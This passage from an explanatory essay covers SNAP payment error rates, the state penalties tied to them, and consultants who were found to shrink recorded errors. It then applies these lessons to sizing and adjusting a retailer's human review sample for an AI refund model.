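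The payment error rate adds overpayments and underpayments, weighted by dollar value, and ignores discrepancies up to a tolerance, currently $58 a month. USDA (2026) put the national rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, against a 6% threshold set by Congress. It published the figure in June 2026, almost nine months after the year ended. The National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways* records the states' complaint that they may learn their position too late to act.

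From October 2027, most states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay a share of SNAP benefits themselves. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, give that share as 5% for rates from 6%, 10% from 8%, and 15% from 10%. Nebraska's rate is 5.90%, and they estimate that reaching 6% would cost the state about $20 million. If the rate were a simple share of 1,000 cases, its standard error would be about 0.75 percentage points, so chance could easily put Nebraska on either side of 6%. Weighting by dollars probably makes the estimate even less precise, since a few large errors can move it. The states are right to worry about this imprecision, though it doesn't make a small random sample unrepresentative.

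The law also delays the charge for states with error rates of 13.33% or more. Maryland lost the delay when its rate fell from 13.6% to 13.08%, and it may now owe about $220 million for the first year. Bergh and Rosenbaum, who write for a think tank that opposes the cuts, want a two-year delay for every state. Turman objects in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* (2026) that a delay would let states with high error rates keep charging federal taxpayers for improper benefits.

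Financial incentives give states a reason both to reduce errors and to find fewer of them. In 2015, when states could earn bonuses for low or falling error rates, the USDA Office of Inspector General reported on eight states. In all eight, consultants or review committees had worked to shrink errors that state reviewers had found. In one case, a reviewer had found a $164 overpayment. The consultant suggested averaging child-support income over a longer period than usual and asking the recipient about unreported childcare costs. The recorded error fell to $84. Nobody examined cases with no recorded errors as closely, although doing so might have revealed errors there too.

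In seven of the states, reported error rates were on average 55% lower in the year after the state hired a consultant than in the year before. The agency that ran SNAP objected that the auditors had not documented other possible causes. A state is also most likely to hire help after an unusually bad year, when its rate might have fallen anyway. The case files are better evidence, since they show that reviewers' efforts to offset errors lowered one state's reported rate from 3.86% to 3.45%.

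According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Department of Children and Families Agrees to Pay $17.5 Million*, the government recovered over $60 million from several states and a consultant in the investigation that followed. The Florida settlement resolved allegations without a finding of liability. In another settlement, the Department reports, Virginia's agency admitted hiring a consultant to reduce its error rate.

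The retailer has a similar weak point, because a more experienced colleague rechecks the decisions that a reviewer has faulted. If that colleague's bonus depended on a low error rate, the retailer would have the same problem alleged in Florida. The colleague should have no stake in the result, use the same evidence and policy as everyone else, and recheck some accepted decisions too. For SNAP, the Inspector General went further and proposed that the federal agency or an independent third party do all the reviews, if the benefits justified the cost. A panel of the National Academy had recommended federal reviews in 1987.

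Even an honestly measured error rate can reward the wrong behaviour. The payment error rate leaves out eligible households that a state turned away. States also review a sample of denials, but Bergh and Rosenbaum point out that no comparable penalty depends on the results. They report that some states have made benefits harder to get while trying to reduce errors. If the retailer rewarded its refund team only for reducing false approvals, the team could succeed by refusing more people.

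### What a smaller sample costs

The retailer reviews 200 decisions a day at 2 each, which costs 400. With the running score, it notices a doubling in errors after 6.2 days, or about 1,240 reviews. If it cuts the sample and adjusts the score to match, it still needs roughly the same number of reviews, so halving the sample doubles the delay. Each day of delay adds 90 errors at 50 each, which costs 4,500.

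Let n be the number of reviews a day and c the chance on any day that the error rate doubles. The average daily cost is then

2n + c × (1,240/n) × 4,500

and it is lowest when n = √(c × 5,580,000 ÷ 2).

| How often the error rate doubles | Cheapest number of reviews a day | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Four times a year | 175 | 7 days |
| Once a year | 87 | 14 days |
| Once in four years | 44 | 28 days |

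Because of the square root, a process that changes a quarter as often still needs half as many reviews. The calculation covers only doublings and leaves out the time to repair the fault, so the retailer should treat the results as rough guides.

### Can the retailer stop reviewing altogether?

After two years without an alarm, a manager could reasonably argue for ending the sample. Two reviewers find about two errors a day in the sample, compared with about 22 in the escalation queue. They may also have stopped paying attention, in which case the sample provides little except reassurance. Even without the sample, a big change would eventually show up in complaints or the accounts.

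Whether dropping the sample saves money depends on how long other signals would take to reveal a doubling. If they take 100 days, each doubling costs the retailer 450,000 by then, and dropping the sample is cheaper only if doublings happen less often than about once in twelve years. If an error costs 1 instead of 50, such as the wrong flavour on a yoghurt, dropping the sample is cheaper unless doublings happen more often than about once in three months.

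For refunds, two years without a doubling can't establish that changes are rare enough to justify a smaller sample. By the rule of three, that record is still compatible with 1.5 doublings a year, which would justify a sample of about 107 a day. The retailer would need 36 years without a doubling to be 95% confident that they happen less than once every 12 years. The record might also be clean because reviewers confirm everything, so they should pass a test with planted errors before the sample shrinks.

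A sensible rule would be to halve the sample after three months without an alarm and halve it again after another three, but keep at least 50 a day. Those 50 should include a few from every important group, such as the Polish requests. Checking them would also keep reviewers in practice and provide fresh labels for testing thresholds or an LLM judge. The retailer could not produce those labels quickly if it had no reviewers left.

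The larger sample should come back when the old record no longer describes the current process:

| Event | Why the old record may not apply |
|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or output format | The same request may get a different answer |
| New products, languages, shops or tills | The model has no record on these cases |
| Changed refund policy | A decision that was right last week may now be wrong |
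| An alarm, or one cause that keeps appearing | Something has already gone wrong |
| Sudden shift in the share of refusals or in the scores | The requests or the model may have changed |

Suppliers may update a model without the retailer noticing. To detect this, software can submit the same few hundred old requests every night and compare the labels with the previous night's. Reviewers are needed only if the labels change more than they usually do between identical runs.

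After an update, four reviewers could check 1,200 high-confidence decisions in three days. If they found 12 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 0.6% to 1.7%, which would make a doubling from 1% unlikely. Review takes longer after a policy change because the reviewers have to learn the new policy first. If the return period drops from 30 days to 14, someone also has to correct the labels on the old test cases, or a model that follows the new policy will appear to be getting worse.
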